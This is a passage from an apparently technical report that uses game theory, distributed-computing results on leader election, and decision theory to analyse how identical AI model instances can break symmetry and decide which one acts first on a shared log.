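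Economists have tried to narrow down the equilibria by adding a small imperfection to the game. Levin supposes that each player has a small probability, *z*, of being a type that never gives way, such as a copy that has crashed but looks the same in the log as one that is waiting. The game then has a single equilibrium. If both players have the same costs, gains and *z*, it is the symmetric one, except that the waiting now has a limit. A working copy is certain to have published by time −ln(*z*)/λ, so any copy still waiting after that will never publish. With *z* = 1% and the earlier rate of λ = 0.05 per minute, the limit is 92 minutes.

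Small differences have large effects in this version. If both instances know that one has a 2% chance of never publishing and the other a 1% chance, then by Levin's formula the one with the 1% chance must publish at the start with probability 1/2. Myatt finds the same sensitivity when players don't know each other's gains. As the imperfection shrinks towards zero, a player that appears weaker in advance almost always gives way at once, even if it would gain more from holding out. With an imperfection of fixed size, however, players who look nearly alike do fight. The imperfections that remove the extra equilibria for unequal players still leave identical players with the wasteful symmetric equilibrium.

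The mixed equilibrium also makes strange predictions when the players differ. Each player gives way at a rate that keeps its opponent indifferent between waiting and quitting, so that rate depends on the opponent's gain rather than its own. In Levin's example, waiting costs 1 per unit of time, and winning is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other. The player with less to gain gives way half as fast and wins two-thirds of the time. This is one reason many theorists expect the weaker player to quit immediately instead.

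### Private differences between the players

Two copies of a model with the same weights may still be in different positions. One may have spent an hour on a design that would be awkward to change, and the other may not know this. In Bishop and Cannings' version of the game with private information, each player knows its own gain from following, but only the distribution from which the other's gain is drawn. In the resulting equilibrium, each player uses a definite rule to set its waiting time from its gain, without randomizing, and the player with less to gain gives way first.

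Nalebuff and Riley work out the rule for gains spread evenly between 0 and 1, when waiting lowers a player's payoff by 1 per unit of time. A player with gain *v* waits up to −*v* − ln(1 − *v*) before giving way, which is about 0.19 for a gain of 0.5 and 1.4 for a gain of 0.9. The average delay is 1/6, and each player's average payoff is 1/6 higher than if it gave way at the start. If both gains were known to be 0.5, the average delay would be 1/4 and neither player would do better on average than by giving way at the start. Private differences in gains therefore partly replace the random draws that decide who gives way first in the original game, and they do so with less delay.

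This helps two instances only if their contexts differ in ways that affect how much each gains by following. If both have read nearly the same text, they will arrive at nearly the same gain and waiting time, and may well publish in the same round. The equilibrium also assumes that the gains are independent, which is unlikely when one model assesses two similar tasks. Nalebuff and Riley prove that even with independent gains, a continuum of asymmetric equilibria exists alongside the symmetric one whenever players can see some difference between themselves.

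### Free waiting and deadlines

As the loss from each round of waiting shrinks toward zero, the delay in the symmetric equilibrium grows without limit. At a discount factor of 0.999 per round, the instances in the interface example would wait about 500 rounds on average. If they lose nothing by waiting, no symmetric equilibrium exists. If the other instance were certain to publish eventually, an instance could get 4 for sure by never publishing, so neither would ever publish. If there were some chance that the other would never publish, publishing very late would be better than never publishing, so neither would follow a rule under which it might never publish.

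An instance may also be in this position when its instructions reward a finished program and don't mention time, so that the delay harms only the user. The equilibrium with a definite leader still exists, but two identical instances are the players least able to use it.

Suppose that waiting has a cost again, but that a supervisor will step in at minute *T* and pick a leader at random. If both instances wait until then, each expects 3 minus the cost of waiting. With *c* = 0.1, each prefers this to publishing now whenever fewer than 10 minutes remain. If the supervisor promises to step in after 8 minutes, both instances wait the full 8 and expect 2.2 each, more than the 2 they would expect without a supervisor. If the supervisor promises to step in after 30 minutes, the instances give way at the usual rate for the first 20 minutes. In 14% of cases neither has given way by then, and both wait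 for the supervisor. Each instance expects 2 overall, the same as without a supervisor. These figures are calculated for this example, but the rule behind them comes from Hendricks and colleagues: players stop giving way once leading is worth no more than waiting for the deadline.

The result is different if the job lapses at a deadline, because leading is then worth more than the final payoff right up to the last moment. Hendricks and colleagues show that in continuous time, this leaves no equilibrium in which players give way gradually and at random. Their example is a firm that loses its oil lease unless it drills by a certain date. If play proceeds in rounds, such an equilibrium does exist and can be found by working backwards. In the interface example with discounting, each instance publishes with probability 1/3 in the last round, 1/6 in the round before, then 1/9, 1/11 and 1/12, with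 the probability falling towards 0.079 in still earlier rounds. With ten rounds, there is a 7% chance that nobody publishes and the job is lost.

A deadline also lets a small difference between the instances decide which one publishes. Suppose that publishing stops being worthwhile for the storage instance at minute 40, when too little time remains for it to benefit, but not for the display instance until minute 50. After minute 40, the storage instance will never publish, so the display instance has to. The storage instance therefore has no reason to publish just before minute 40 either. The display instance can foresee this from the start, so it publishes immediately. Hendricks and colleagues give the general condition for this outcome, and find that players give way gradually before such a deadline only if leading stops being worthwhile for both at exactly the same time. They expect this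 only in symmetric games, so it is a rare coincidence for most firms but the normal case for copies.

### Waiting for a volunteer

One leader may still be enough when there are more than two copies. If ten copies need a shared interface, any of them can publish it and the other nine can follow. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff modeled this in 1984 as a war of attrition over who will supply a public good, something that benefits everyone once one person has paid for it.

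The calculation for two instances extends to larger groups when all players have the same known gain. With *n* instances, any of the other *n* − 1 may publish first, so each needs to publish at a rate of only *c*/((*n* − 1)*v*) to keep the rest indifferent between publishing and waiting. The average delay is (*n* − 1)*v*/(*nc*), which increases with *n*. With *v* = 2 and *c* = 0.1, it is 10 minutes for two instances, 13.3 for three and 18 for ten, and it approaches 20 as the group grows. Each instance still earns only 2.

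Private differences reverse this. Levin describes penguins standing at the water's edge until one jumps in and shows the others whether there are sharks. In the symmetric equilibrium, a penguin with a given gain from not going first waits longer in a larger group, in proportion to the number of other penguins. But a larger group is more likely to include a penguin that has almost nothing to gain by holding back. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each penguin loses 1 per unit of time it waits, Levin's formulas imply an average delay of 0.17 for two or three penguins and 0.08 for ten. If all ten had a known gain of 0.5, the average delay would be 0.45.

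Whether adding more copies to a job helps may therefore depend on how different their situations are. The favorable result relies on some copies having gains close to zero. If all the copies gained nearly the same amount from following, the group would behave more like the identical players.

Some jobs need several volunteers. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer studied this as the "generalized war of attrition", and Levin explains it with a faculty meeting that can't end until five people agree to join a committee. If those who have volunteered must still sit through the rest of the meeting and pay attention, each person picks a time to volunteer and keeps to it, however many others have already come forward. If volunteers can do other work while they sit there, the early places fill faster. As the burden of staying approaches zero for those who have volunteered, the first four places fill almost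 immediately, and nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the fifth volunteer. By the same logic, if instances can return to their own work as soon as they take a share of an unwelcome job, most of the delay would be over the last share.

A time limit can determine who volunteers, as it did for the storage and display instances. Marc Bilodeau and Al Slivinski's 1996 model of volunteering has one. In Myatt's description, the service provides benefits only until the limit, so a player gains less from it as the limit approaches. The less a player values the service, the sooner they reach the point where they will hold out to the end. The others know this, so the waiting can unravel back to the start, as it does with two players. Copies with the same values would all reach that point together, so the limit alone couldn't determine which one volunteers.

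### When waiting is harmless or profitable for a while

In the models so far, delay reduces payoffs from the start. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* drops this assumption and lets payoffs rise and fall at random, so waiting may be harmful at some times and not at others. When following is always at least as good as leading or tying, the symmetric equilibrium depends on when a player would publish if it knew that the other never would. Neither player gives way before the latest time that is best for such a player. After that, each player's rate of giving way is the expected loss from a little more delay, divided by F − L. Each player's payoff equals what it could have got by leading alone at the best time.

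The familiar rate *c*/*v* is a special case. In another case, suppose each instance has 20 minutes of other useful work before the missing interface holds it up, and then loses 0.1 per minute. Neither publishes in the first 20 minutes. After that, each publishes at a rate of 0.05 per minute, so the average delay before one of them publishes is 30 minutes. The theory therefore predicts an empty log at minute 15, and neither instance would have lost anything by then.

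In the paper's main example, two firms compete in a declining market with fluctuating revenue, and each wants the other to leave. At first, both stay even while losing money, because revenue may recover. Once revenue falls below a threshold, each firm leaves at a rate that increases as revenue drops. If revenue climbs back above the threshold, both stay again, so a war of attrition can pause and resume. The theorem doesn't cover free waiting in the interface example, because it assumes that payoffs don't suddenly drop if nobody ever moves.

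According to the same paper, in the equilibria without randomness a player can get the follower's role only by threatening to do nothing for longer than the other. The players therefore "compete in the credibility of taking no action", and two copies of a model have the same credibility.

In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, both players know that they must make a change eventually, but each profits for as long as it waits. The player that changes second suffers a penalty. The main example is two shops with old stock to sell after the cost of new stock has gone up. The first to raise its price loses its customers to the other. The second shop's stock then runs down faster, so that shop risks advertising a low price with empty shelves. Stock of this kind makes waiting possible and also limits how long it can last. The paper lists an unused allocation of AI compute as another possible example.

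Suppose two instances must move from an old interface to a new one by minute 60. Each gains 0.1 for every minute it stays on the old one, and the second to move loses 2 because it has to redo work. In the paper's equilibrium, each instance picks a moment at random between minutes 40 and 60, with every moment equally likely. On average, the first move comes just before minute 47 and each instance earns 4. If both waited until minute 60 and a coin flip decided who counted as second, they would earn 5 each on average. But they couldn't keep to that plan, because either could avoid the penalty by moving a moment earlier.

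In this case, both instances would rather be first than follow when the change happens, but the log stays empty for 40 minutes because each benefits from delaying. A long silence is therefore not enough to show that two instances are waiting because each wants to follow.

The result depends on players fixing their dates in advance and keeping to them even after the other has moved. The authors defend this assumption for shops that schedule price changes and factories that book maintenance, where changing plans is expensive. An instance that reads the log can change its plan with almost no effort. Once the other had moved and the penalty was unavoidable, it would do better to stay on the old interface until minute 60. The authors acknowledge that their equilibrium may not hold when players can freely revise their dates.

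## Why identical programs need randomness or a label to take turns

In the symmetric equilibria of a war of attrition, two instances take different roles only because each makes its own random draws. A program that makes no random draws is deterministic, so its state and input determine what it does next. Two copies of such a program that start in the same state and read the same text can never take different roles, however capable the program is.

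### Why the copies stay in step

Suppose two copies of a deterministic program work in rounds and share a log. Each copy's state includes everything it has read and written so far. This state determines whether the copy acts or waits and, if it acts, what it writes in the log. At the end of each round, both copies read the log and update their states.

The proof is by induction over rounds. The copies start in the same state. Suppose they are in the same state at the start of some round. They run the same program, so they make the same choice. If both wait, both then read an unchanged log. If both act, each writes an entry and then reads it next to an identical one from the other copy. In both cases they receive the same input, so they start the next round in the same state. They are therefore in the same state in every round.

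So in each round, either both copies act or both wait. In the interface example, if the rule is "publish in round three", both publish in round three and clash. If the rule is "after a clash, let the other go first", both wait after the clash. Discussion doesn't help, because if one copy writes "you go first", the other writes it too.

### Leader election in anonymous networks

Computer scientists call the general problem leader election, in which exactly one of several processes must declare itself the leader. In 1980, Angluin proved that some systems of identical processes cannot solve this problem. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) presents the result for a ring of processes that exchange messages with their neighbors. The processes all run the same deterministic code, start in the same state and have no names or numbers to distinguish them. If they run in step, they send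 and receive the same messages in every round, so if one declares itself the leader, they all do.

The lemma behind this result shows that a symmetric deterministic system has at least one run in which matching processes move in step and stay in the same state. If messages arrive at uneven times, one process may happen to get ahead of the others. But no deterministic program can guarantee a leader, because a run in which nobody gets ahead is always possible.

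Angluin's model gave the processes more help than two copies with a shared log have. According to *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007), any two neighbors could toss a coin together, and one always got a 1 and the other a 0, so two processes could always elect a leader. She showed that even with these tosses, there are infinitely many network shapes in which no program can elect a leader in bounded time without error. The result for two deterministic copies comes from the simpler induction above.

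Itai and Rodeh showed that processes in a ring of known size can single out one of themselves if each makes its own random draws. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes how the processes send messages around the ring in phases until the pattern distinguishes one of them. They need to know the ring's size because the two halves of a ring of 2*n* processes might draw the same random numbers for a long time. One process in each half could then be chosen, as if each half were a complete ring of *n*. Copies on a shared log could make a similar mistake if they didn't know how many of them the developer had started.

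Random draws can't guarantee a leader by a fixed time. If a randomized program always finished within ten rounds, it would finish even when every process happened to draw the same numbers. But in that case the processes behave like deterministic copies, which can't elect a leader.

### A log without names

*The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) analyzes a "blackboard" that closely resembles a shared log. Every process can post to it and reads it at the end of each round. Entries don't show who wrote them, and their order within a round reveals nothing. Each process gets its random bits from a source, which it may share with other processes.

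A proof shows that identical processes that draw random bits and communicate through a blackboard eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one source of bits supplies exactly one process. Two processes with separate sources draw different bits within *t* rounds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, and the blackboard shows the difference one round later. If they share a source, they never differ. Four processes also fail if two share one source and two share another, because each process behaves identically to the one that shares its source. Three processes succeed if only two of them share a source, since the third can lead.

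Processes can do more with private channels than with a blackboard. Suppose five processes try to elect a leader, with two sharing one source of randomness and three sharing another. They can never succeed using a blackboard, but Fraigniaud and colleagues show that with private channels, the two can match up with two of the three, leaving the remaining process to lead.

### Drawing numbers to settle the order

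Two copies that can draw random bits can use them to decide which one leads. Each draws *k* bits and posts them in the log as a number. The copy with the lower number leads, and if the numbers are the same, both draw again. There are 2ᵏ equally likely numbers, so the chance of a tie is 2⁻ᵏ, which is one half for a single bit, about one in a thousand for ten bits and about one in a million for twenty.

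In the interface example, each copy leads half the time and follows the other half, which is worth 3 on average. If posting the numbers takes one round and the discount factor is 0.9, each copy can expect about 2.7, compared with 1.84 in the symmetric equilibrium without posted numbers. Once the numbers are in the log, neither copy gains by departing from the rule, because following it is one of the two equilibria in which one copy leads and the other follows.

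However, a copy that wants to follow has a reason to cheat by posting the highest possible number. If both do this, they tie every time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests a remedy with its method of combining random numbers from all players so that no player can change the odds by choosing its own number. Here, each copy could post a long random number, which serves as its name, and one extra bit. If the extra bits match, the lower name leads, and if they differ, the higher name leads. As long as one copy draws its extra bit fairly, the other has an even chance of leading, no matter what it posts. Each copy must post before it sees the other's entry.

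Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) prove in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* that agreeing on an order is as hard as choosing different actions. They study the XOR game, in which two players choose between two actions and succeed only if their choices differ. In the general version, *n* players choose among *n* actions and all the choices must differ. The players are "homogeneous", meaning that any two of them produce the same output when given the same input and random bits.

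Their theorem covers players that each draw and share *k* bits. It states that the players' best chance of choosing different actions equals their chance of agreeing on an order, which is

2ᵏ(2ᵏ − 1) … (2ᵏ − *n* + 1) / 2ⁿᵏ.

If two players each draw k random bits and share them, their strings differ with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. With any number of players, if all the strings differ, the players can sort them and take the actions in that order. Players with matching strings choose the same action, unless they also make private random draws that could lead them to choose differently.

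By the theorem, telling identical copies to take turns isn't enough. They also have to agree on who goes first, and for that they need random bits or a label. If ten copies must fill ten different roles and each draws a random ten-bit number, all ten numbers differ about 96% of the time. If they only need one leader, only the lowest number has to be unique, and they succeed about 99.5% of the time.

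Patil and colleagues also tested the idea on small neural networks trained by trial and error. In their method, Diamond Attention, every agent draws a random number at each step and shares it. Each agent ignores those with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number considers only the task, while the agent with the lowest also considers all the others. This method succeeded every time in the two-player XOR game. Six standard methods with a shared policy scored 0 when each agent took its highest-rated action, and 0.5, the same as flipping two fair coins, when the agents sampled their actions.

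One other method, MAT, also succeeded every time in this game, but it processes the agents in a fixed order, which amounts to a label. Agents with random noise inside the network instead of shared numbers scored no better than the standard methods. Diamond Attention itself scored 0 when Patil and colleagues trained it with two players and three actions and then added a third player, and it failed to learn the game with five players.

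### Acting at random in larger groups

Copies can also skip the posted numbers and simply act at random. If each of *N* copies acts independently with probability *p*, a particular copy acts alone with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. Any of the *N* copies could be that one, so the chance that exactly one acts is

*N**p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹.

The chance that exactly one copy moves is highest at *p* = 1/*N*, because its derivative with respect to *p*, *N*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻²(1 − *Np*), is positive below that value and negative above it. The chance is then (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ⁻¹, which is 50% for two copies, 44% for three and 39% for ten. It never falls below 1/*e*, or about 37%, so even a very large group needs fewer than three rounds on average if the copies can try again after each failed round.

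The program needs the number of copies to set a suitable probability of acting. If ten copies each act with probability 1/2, exactly one acts in only 1% of rounds. If two copies each act with probability 1/10, exactly one acts in 18% of rounds.

If a clash can't be undone, *p* should be lower than 1/*N*. With two copies and *p* = 1/2, the first publication is a clash a third of the time. At *p* = 1/10, that falls to about 5%, but the first publication takes more than five rounds on average.

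### What tells real instances apart

Two running instances of a model are rarely identical in every respect. Five differences could give them separate roles.

| Difference | How it can settle the roles | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier, such as a process number | The lower number leads | The instances can't see their own numbers |
| Position in the log | The earlier entry leads | The entries are identical and unsigned, so neither instance knows which is its own |
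| Context, such as an assigned part | A rule links parts to roles, for example "storage leads" | Both have the same part, or they disagree about the rule |
| Sampling | Each draws a number or acts at random | The draws match |
| Response time | The faster instance publishes, and the slower one reads its entry | The gap is shorter than the time it takes to write and read an entry |

Position in the log is probably the easiest of these to overlook. The blackboard model assumes that entries from the same round have no meaningful order, but most real logs store one entry before another. The log therefore orders the instances even if they are identical, much as a lock does in running systems.

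Copies' contexts can differ enough for them to act differently in one task but not in another. In a game where agents gathered food that reappeared in random places, Patil and colleagues' agents did about as well without random numbers, because each agent saw something different. But when agents trained on one simulated battle had to fight a harder one, they won 49.7% of battles with random numbers and none without them.

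A difference between two instances helps them take turns only if it affects what they do. Two instances may explain their reasoning in different words and still both decide to wait, as in some of Mediratta and colleagues' pairs, where each instance left the merging to the other. An explicit rule such as "the lower number leads" helps because it makes the instances act differently based on their numbers, even though the numbers have nothing to do with the job.

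### Whether temperature zero makes a model deterministic

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Two copies with the same prompt should then write the same text, and the induction proof would apply to them.

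*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that, in practice, a prompt can produce different text at temperature zero depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with others. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. Servers choose the order of additions partly by the size of the batch. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks.

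*The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the hardware need not behave randomly. The same calculation on a batch of the same shape can give the same result every time. The text varies mainly because a request may be processed in a different batch each time. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws used for sampling.

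Like batching, prefix caching can lead to different answers to the same request. The server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested caching with every request sent alone, so other users' requests couldn't affect the result, and the answers still differed. This may matter for two instances that share a prompt, since the server could reuse the first instance's stored work for the second.

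Engineers can make a model fully deterministic, but this slows the server down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, but with about 61.5% less throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed determinism could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic operation is used mostly for debugging and verification.

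Temperature zero therefore doesn't guarantee that two copies will behave identically, but it doesn't give them a reliable source of randomness either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An instance that is almost certain to write "wait" will probably write it in any batch. Two copies are more likely to diverge if the choice is close, or if an earlier difference in wording leads them to reason differently. These studies compare answers to single requests rather than the roles that two communicating copies take, so they don't show how often numerical noise breaks a deadlock.

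### When the draws are partly dependent

Two copies' random draws may be neither identical nor fully independent. A simple way to model this is to suppose that the copies get the same draw with probability *r* and otherwise draw independently. They can separate only in the second case, so the chance of separating falls by the factor 1 − *r*. If they post *k* random bits, it becomes

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

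With *r* = 0.3, it can't exceed 70%, however many bits they post. In the one-round interface game, if each instance still publishes with probability 1/3, the chance that they take different roles also falls, from 44% to 31%.

Whether a second attempt helps depends on why the first draws matched. If the chance of a match is 30% each time, regardless of earlier draws, two copies drawing long random numbers need about 1.4 attempts on average to get different ones. If 30% of pairs share a seed permanently, those pairs draw the same numbers every time. This could happen if a developer started two instances from one saved snapshot that included the state of the random number generator.

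Machines that should have separate sources of randomness sometimes don't. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a report that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same security keys for remote logins. They also cite a study in which one in 172 online certificates had a key that shared a factor with another certificate's key, which made both keys breakable.

Independent sampling can also produce matching numbers if a model picks some numbers more often than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 answers 7 with probability 0.6 and gives each of the other numbers equally often. Two independent instances would then match 38% of the time, compared with 10% for fair draws. Giving each instance a separate random number generator is therefore safer than asking the model to make up a number.

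### Waiting by simulating the other copy

An instance could also try to move second without watching the log. If it had the other copy's program, it could run that program to find out what the copy would do, then choose its reply. This works if only one of them does it, because if both do, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end. Both copies then wait forever, even though neither has a rule to wait for a log entry.

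Researchers have studied this problem in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a solution for the prisoner's dilemma called the ε-grounded FairBot. This program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another. Each simulation above it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

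To find the expected depth *D*, note that a program stops at once with probability ε. With probability 1 − ε, it runs one simulation, which then faces the same situation. Therefore

*D* = (1 − ε)(1 + *D*), so *D* = (1 − ε)/ε.

The average depth is 9 simulations when ε = 0.1 and 99 when ε = 0.01. When ε = 0.01, 37% of runs reach a depth of at least 100.

A smaller ε gives a defector less to exploit but makes the programs run longer. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can either give itself 1 or give the other player 3. A program that always defects against a FairBot gets 1 + 3ε on average, while one that cooperates gets 3, so defecting is worse as long as ε is below 2/3.

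In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) called the long chain of simulations at low values of ε wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed. The main alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will, which avoids the chain. But Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible.

Copying the other's choice doesn't help in the interface example, so each program would have to do the opposite. Suppose each publishes at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other and does the opposite. If *q* is the probability that a program publishes, then *q* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/(2 − ε). For ε = 0.1, each program publishes with probability 0.53. The real programs make their own random draws, separate from those in the simulations, so they take different roles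 only about half the time, roughly as often as if each had tossed a coin.

Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. Cooper and colleagues consider three programs that each simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each simulation can then start two more, so the number of simulations can grow faster than the random stops reduce it. If ε is below 1/2, a program ever finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 11% for ε = 0.1.

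Their solution for larger groups is to give all the programs the same random sequence, which sets how deep the simulations go, so every branch stops at the same level. Two copies in the interface example couldn't use this method to take different roles. If both used the same sequence and the rule of doing the opposite of what the other does, their simulations would stop at the same depth and return the same answer, so both would publish or both would wait.

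## What changes when the players know they are copies

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that this condition doesn't suit players who know they reason identically, because if one changed its strategy, the other would make the same change. Two instances of a model may be in this position. If one concludes that it should wait for the other to publish, it has good reason to expect the other to conclude the same.

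### Three ways to judge a decision

Philosophers disagree about whether that expectation should affect what a copy does. They often debate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the two choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

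Causal decision theorists judge an option by what it would cause. On this view, each twin should defect, because the twins can't affect each other and each gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* accepts that one twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too, but holds that a good decision aims at good results, not signs of them. Causal decision theorists therefore still apply the Nash test, even to perfect copies.

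Evidential decision theorists judge an option by how good the news would be that one had chosen it. They recommend cooperating, because news of one's own cooperation implies that the twin cooperated too. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same answer with their functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that both twins compute. Each twin asks which output would have the best result, knowing that the other's output will be the same. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums this up as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision function to behave.

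Evidential and functional reasoners can still disagree about two copies. Suppose a slow server sometimes delays both instances, so when one is silent, the other tends to be silent too. A simple evidential reasoner could treat the fact that it published quickly as evidence that the server is fast and the other instance is about to publish. A functional reasoner would ignore that link, because the server doesn't compute the decision.

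In the interface example, the better option depends on what the other copy does. In the one-round game, a causal reasoner should publish if it thinks the other's chance of publishing is below 1/3, and wait if it thinks the chance is higher. If it also treats its own leaning as evidence about the other copy, it can't settle on either option. Leaning towards waiting suggests that the other will wait, which makes publishing better, while leaning towards publishing suggests that the other will publish, which makes waiting better. Its reasoning is stable only if it publishes with the equilibrium probability of 1/3.

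For an evidential or functional reasoner, "wait" means that both copies wait, and "publish" means that both publish. Both options are then worth 0.

### Superrationality

The idea of choosing for everyone who reasons alike comes from Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He first set it out in a 1983 magazine column, after inviting twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend made one choice, which was used against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing.

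Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, though neither child's answer causes the other's. So the players only have to compare everyone cooperating, which pays $57 each, with everyone defecting, which pays $19 each. He called players superrational if they reason this way and know that the others do too.

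Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Several of the cooperators gave reasons unrelated to his argument, such as not wanting a magazine to print that they had defected. The friends were bright but had different habits of thought, so the result is little evidence of how copies would choose, since copies have a much better reason to expect one another to make the same choice.

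*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) formalized this idea by defining a "Hofstadter equilibrium" of a symmetric game as the best outcome in which both players make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is mutual cooperation. In the interface example, the only such outcomes are a clash and a lapsed job, which are equally worthless, so both fit the definition.

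Hofstadter dealt with this difficulty by letting players randomize. In his "Platonia dilemma", a donor offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't contact each other. The prize goes to whoever replies, but only if exactly one person does. If a superrational player simply replied or stayed silent, all twenty would do the same and nobody would win. Each should reply with probability 1/20. Someone then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance of winning is just under 2%.

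In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, randomizing doesn't help. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each receives an average of 1 + 3*p* − *p*² under Hofstadter's payoffs. This average is highest at *p* = 1, when both players always cooperate.

### Identical reasoning and different roles

Hofstadter also describes a situation close to that of two instances each hoping the other will move first. You and your friend Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts are on the same night. You prefer concert A, but you would love a report on concert B from someone who hears music as you do. The more alike you are, the more useful Jane's report would be, and the less likely she is to go to B.

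*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post on a discussion forum, turns this into a general objection. It describes two games in which two exact copies each choose heads or tails. In the first, they win a point each if their choices match, and they can win every time by using any shared rule, such as picking the option that comes first alphabetically. In the second, they win only if their choices differ. Their best strategy is to choose at random, which wins half the time, unless their random draws are also identical, in which case they always lose.

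Yet the two games differ only in their labels. Swapping "heads" and "tails" for one player turns a game of matching into a game of differing. Classical game theorists consider the games equivalent, but superrational players do twice as well in one as in the other. The post's author accepts the reasoning in both cases and concludes that theories of this kind won't lead to a tidy game theory. Exact copies can't reach some outcomes. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) likewise excludes any outcome in which one copy accepts an offer and the other refuses an identical one.

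One commenter replied that if players can see their numbers, player 1 can take one option and player 2 the other. The author answered that twins who can see their numbers no longer have to act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. Another commenter, who works on distributed computing, said that agreeing and taking different roles are separate problems in that field, so it is no surprise that copies find one easier. This commenter suggested that the copies exchange random numbers, and the author agreed that this works if the copies draw them independently.

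In the interface example, the instances could relabel their options from "publish" and "wait" to "use the storage instance's interface" and "use the display instance's interface". They would then succeed by choosing the same option, and a shared rule such as alphabetical order would pick the display instance's interface. To act on that choice, each instance has to know which part it is building, so the new labels help only because the instances already differ in this way.

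The author's worry about the prisoner's dilemma matters less if the copies choose a rule before they know their numbers. The rule "player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects" gives them 0 and 5. That average of 2.5 is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so no copy would choose the rule without knowing which player it would be. In the interface example, by contrast, a rule that assigns roles averages 3, far more than acting alike. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, expect choices of this kind to be common when AI systems share source code or learned parameters, since someone must fix the plan before the systems know where they will start.

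### The best joint policy for the interface example

A joint policy is a single rule chosen on the assumption that every copy will follow it. Suppose the copies have no labels and use no numbers in the log, so the rule can only give a probability of publishing. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations from the example's assumed payoffs (F = 4, L = 2, B = 0).

With an early and a late period, the copies take different roles with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and each then earns 3 on average. The payoff to each is

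6*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/2 and equals 1.5. The equilibrium probability of 1/3 gives 4/3.

In rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 and no last round, the copies try again whenever both have waited. The value *V* of the policy to each copy satisfies

*V* = 6*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.9(1 − *p*)²*V*, so *V* = 6*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.9(1 − *p*)²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 9*p*² + 2*p* − 1 = 0, so *p* ≈ 0.24 and *V* ≈ 2.28. The copies wait 1.4 rounds on average before one of them publishes. They clash in 14% of cases, compared with 4% in equilibrium, but they gain much more from the shorter wait than they lose from the extra clashes.

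| How the copies choose | Payoff to each, two periods | Payoff to each, rounds | Average rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes its best reply to the other | 1.33 | 1.84 | 5.6 |
| Best joint policy with independent draws | 1.5 | 2.28 | 1.4 |
| An assigned order | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Independent players wait too long because each chooses its best reply without counting how much its publication benefits the other. At the equilibrium probability, a copy does equally well by publishing or waiting, but publishing raises the other copy's expected payoff by exactly 2, since the other may get to follow and won't have to wait any longer. As *p* rises, publishing becomes worse than waiting for the copy that does it, and the benefit to the other shrinks. At *p* ≈ 0.24, publishing lowers the publisher's expected payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 1, so no further change in the probability helps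 the pair.

For any discount factor δ, the solution is simple. If *s* is the square root of 1 − δ, then

*p* = *s*/(1 + *s*) and *V* = 3/(1 + *s*).

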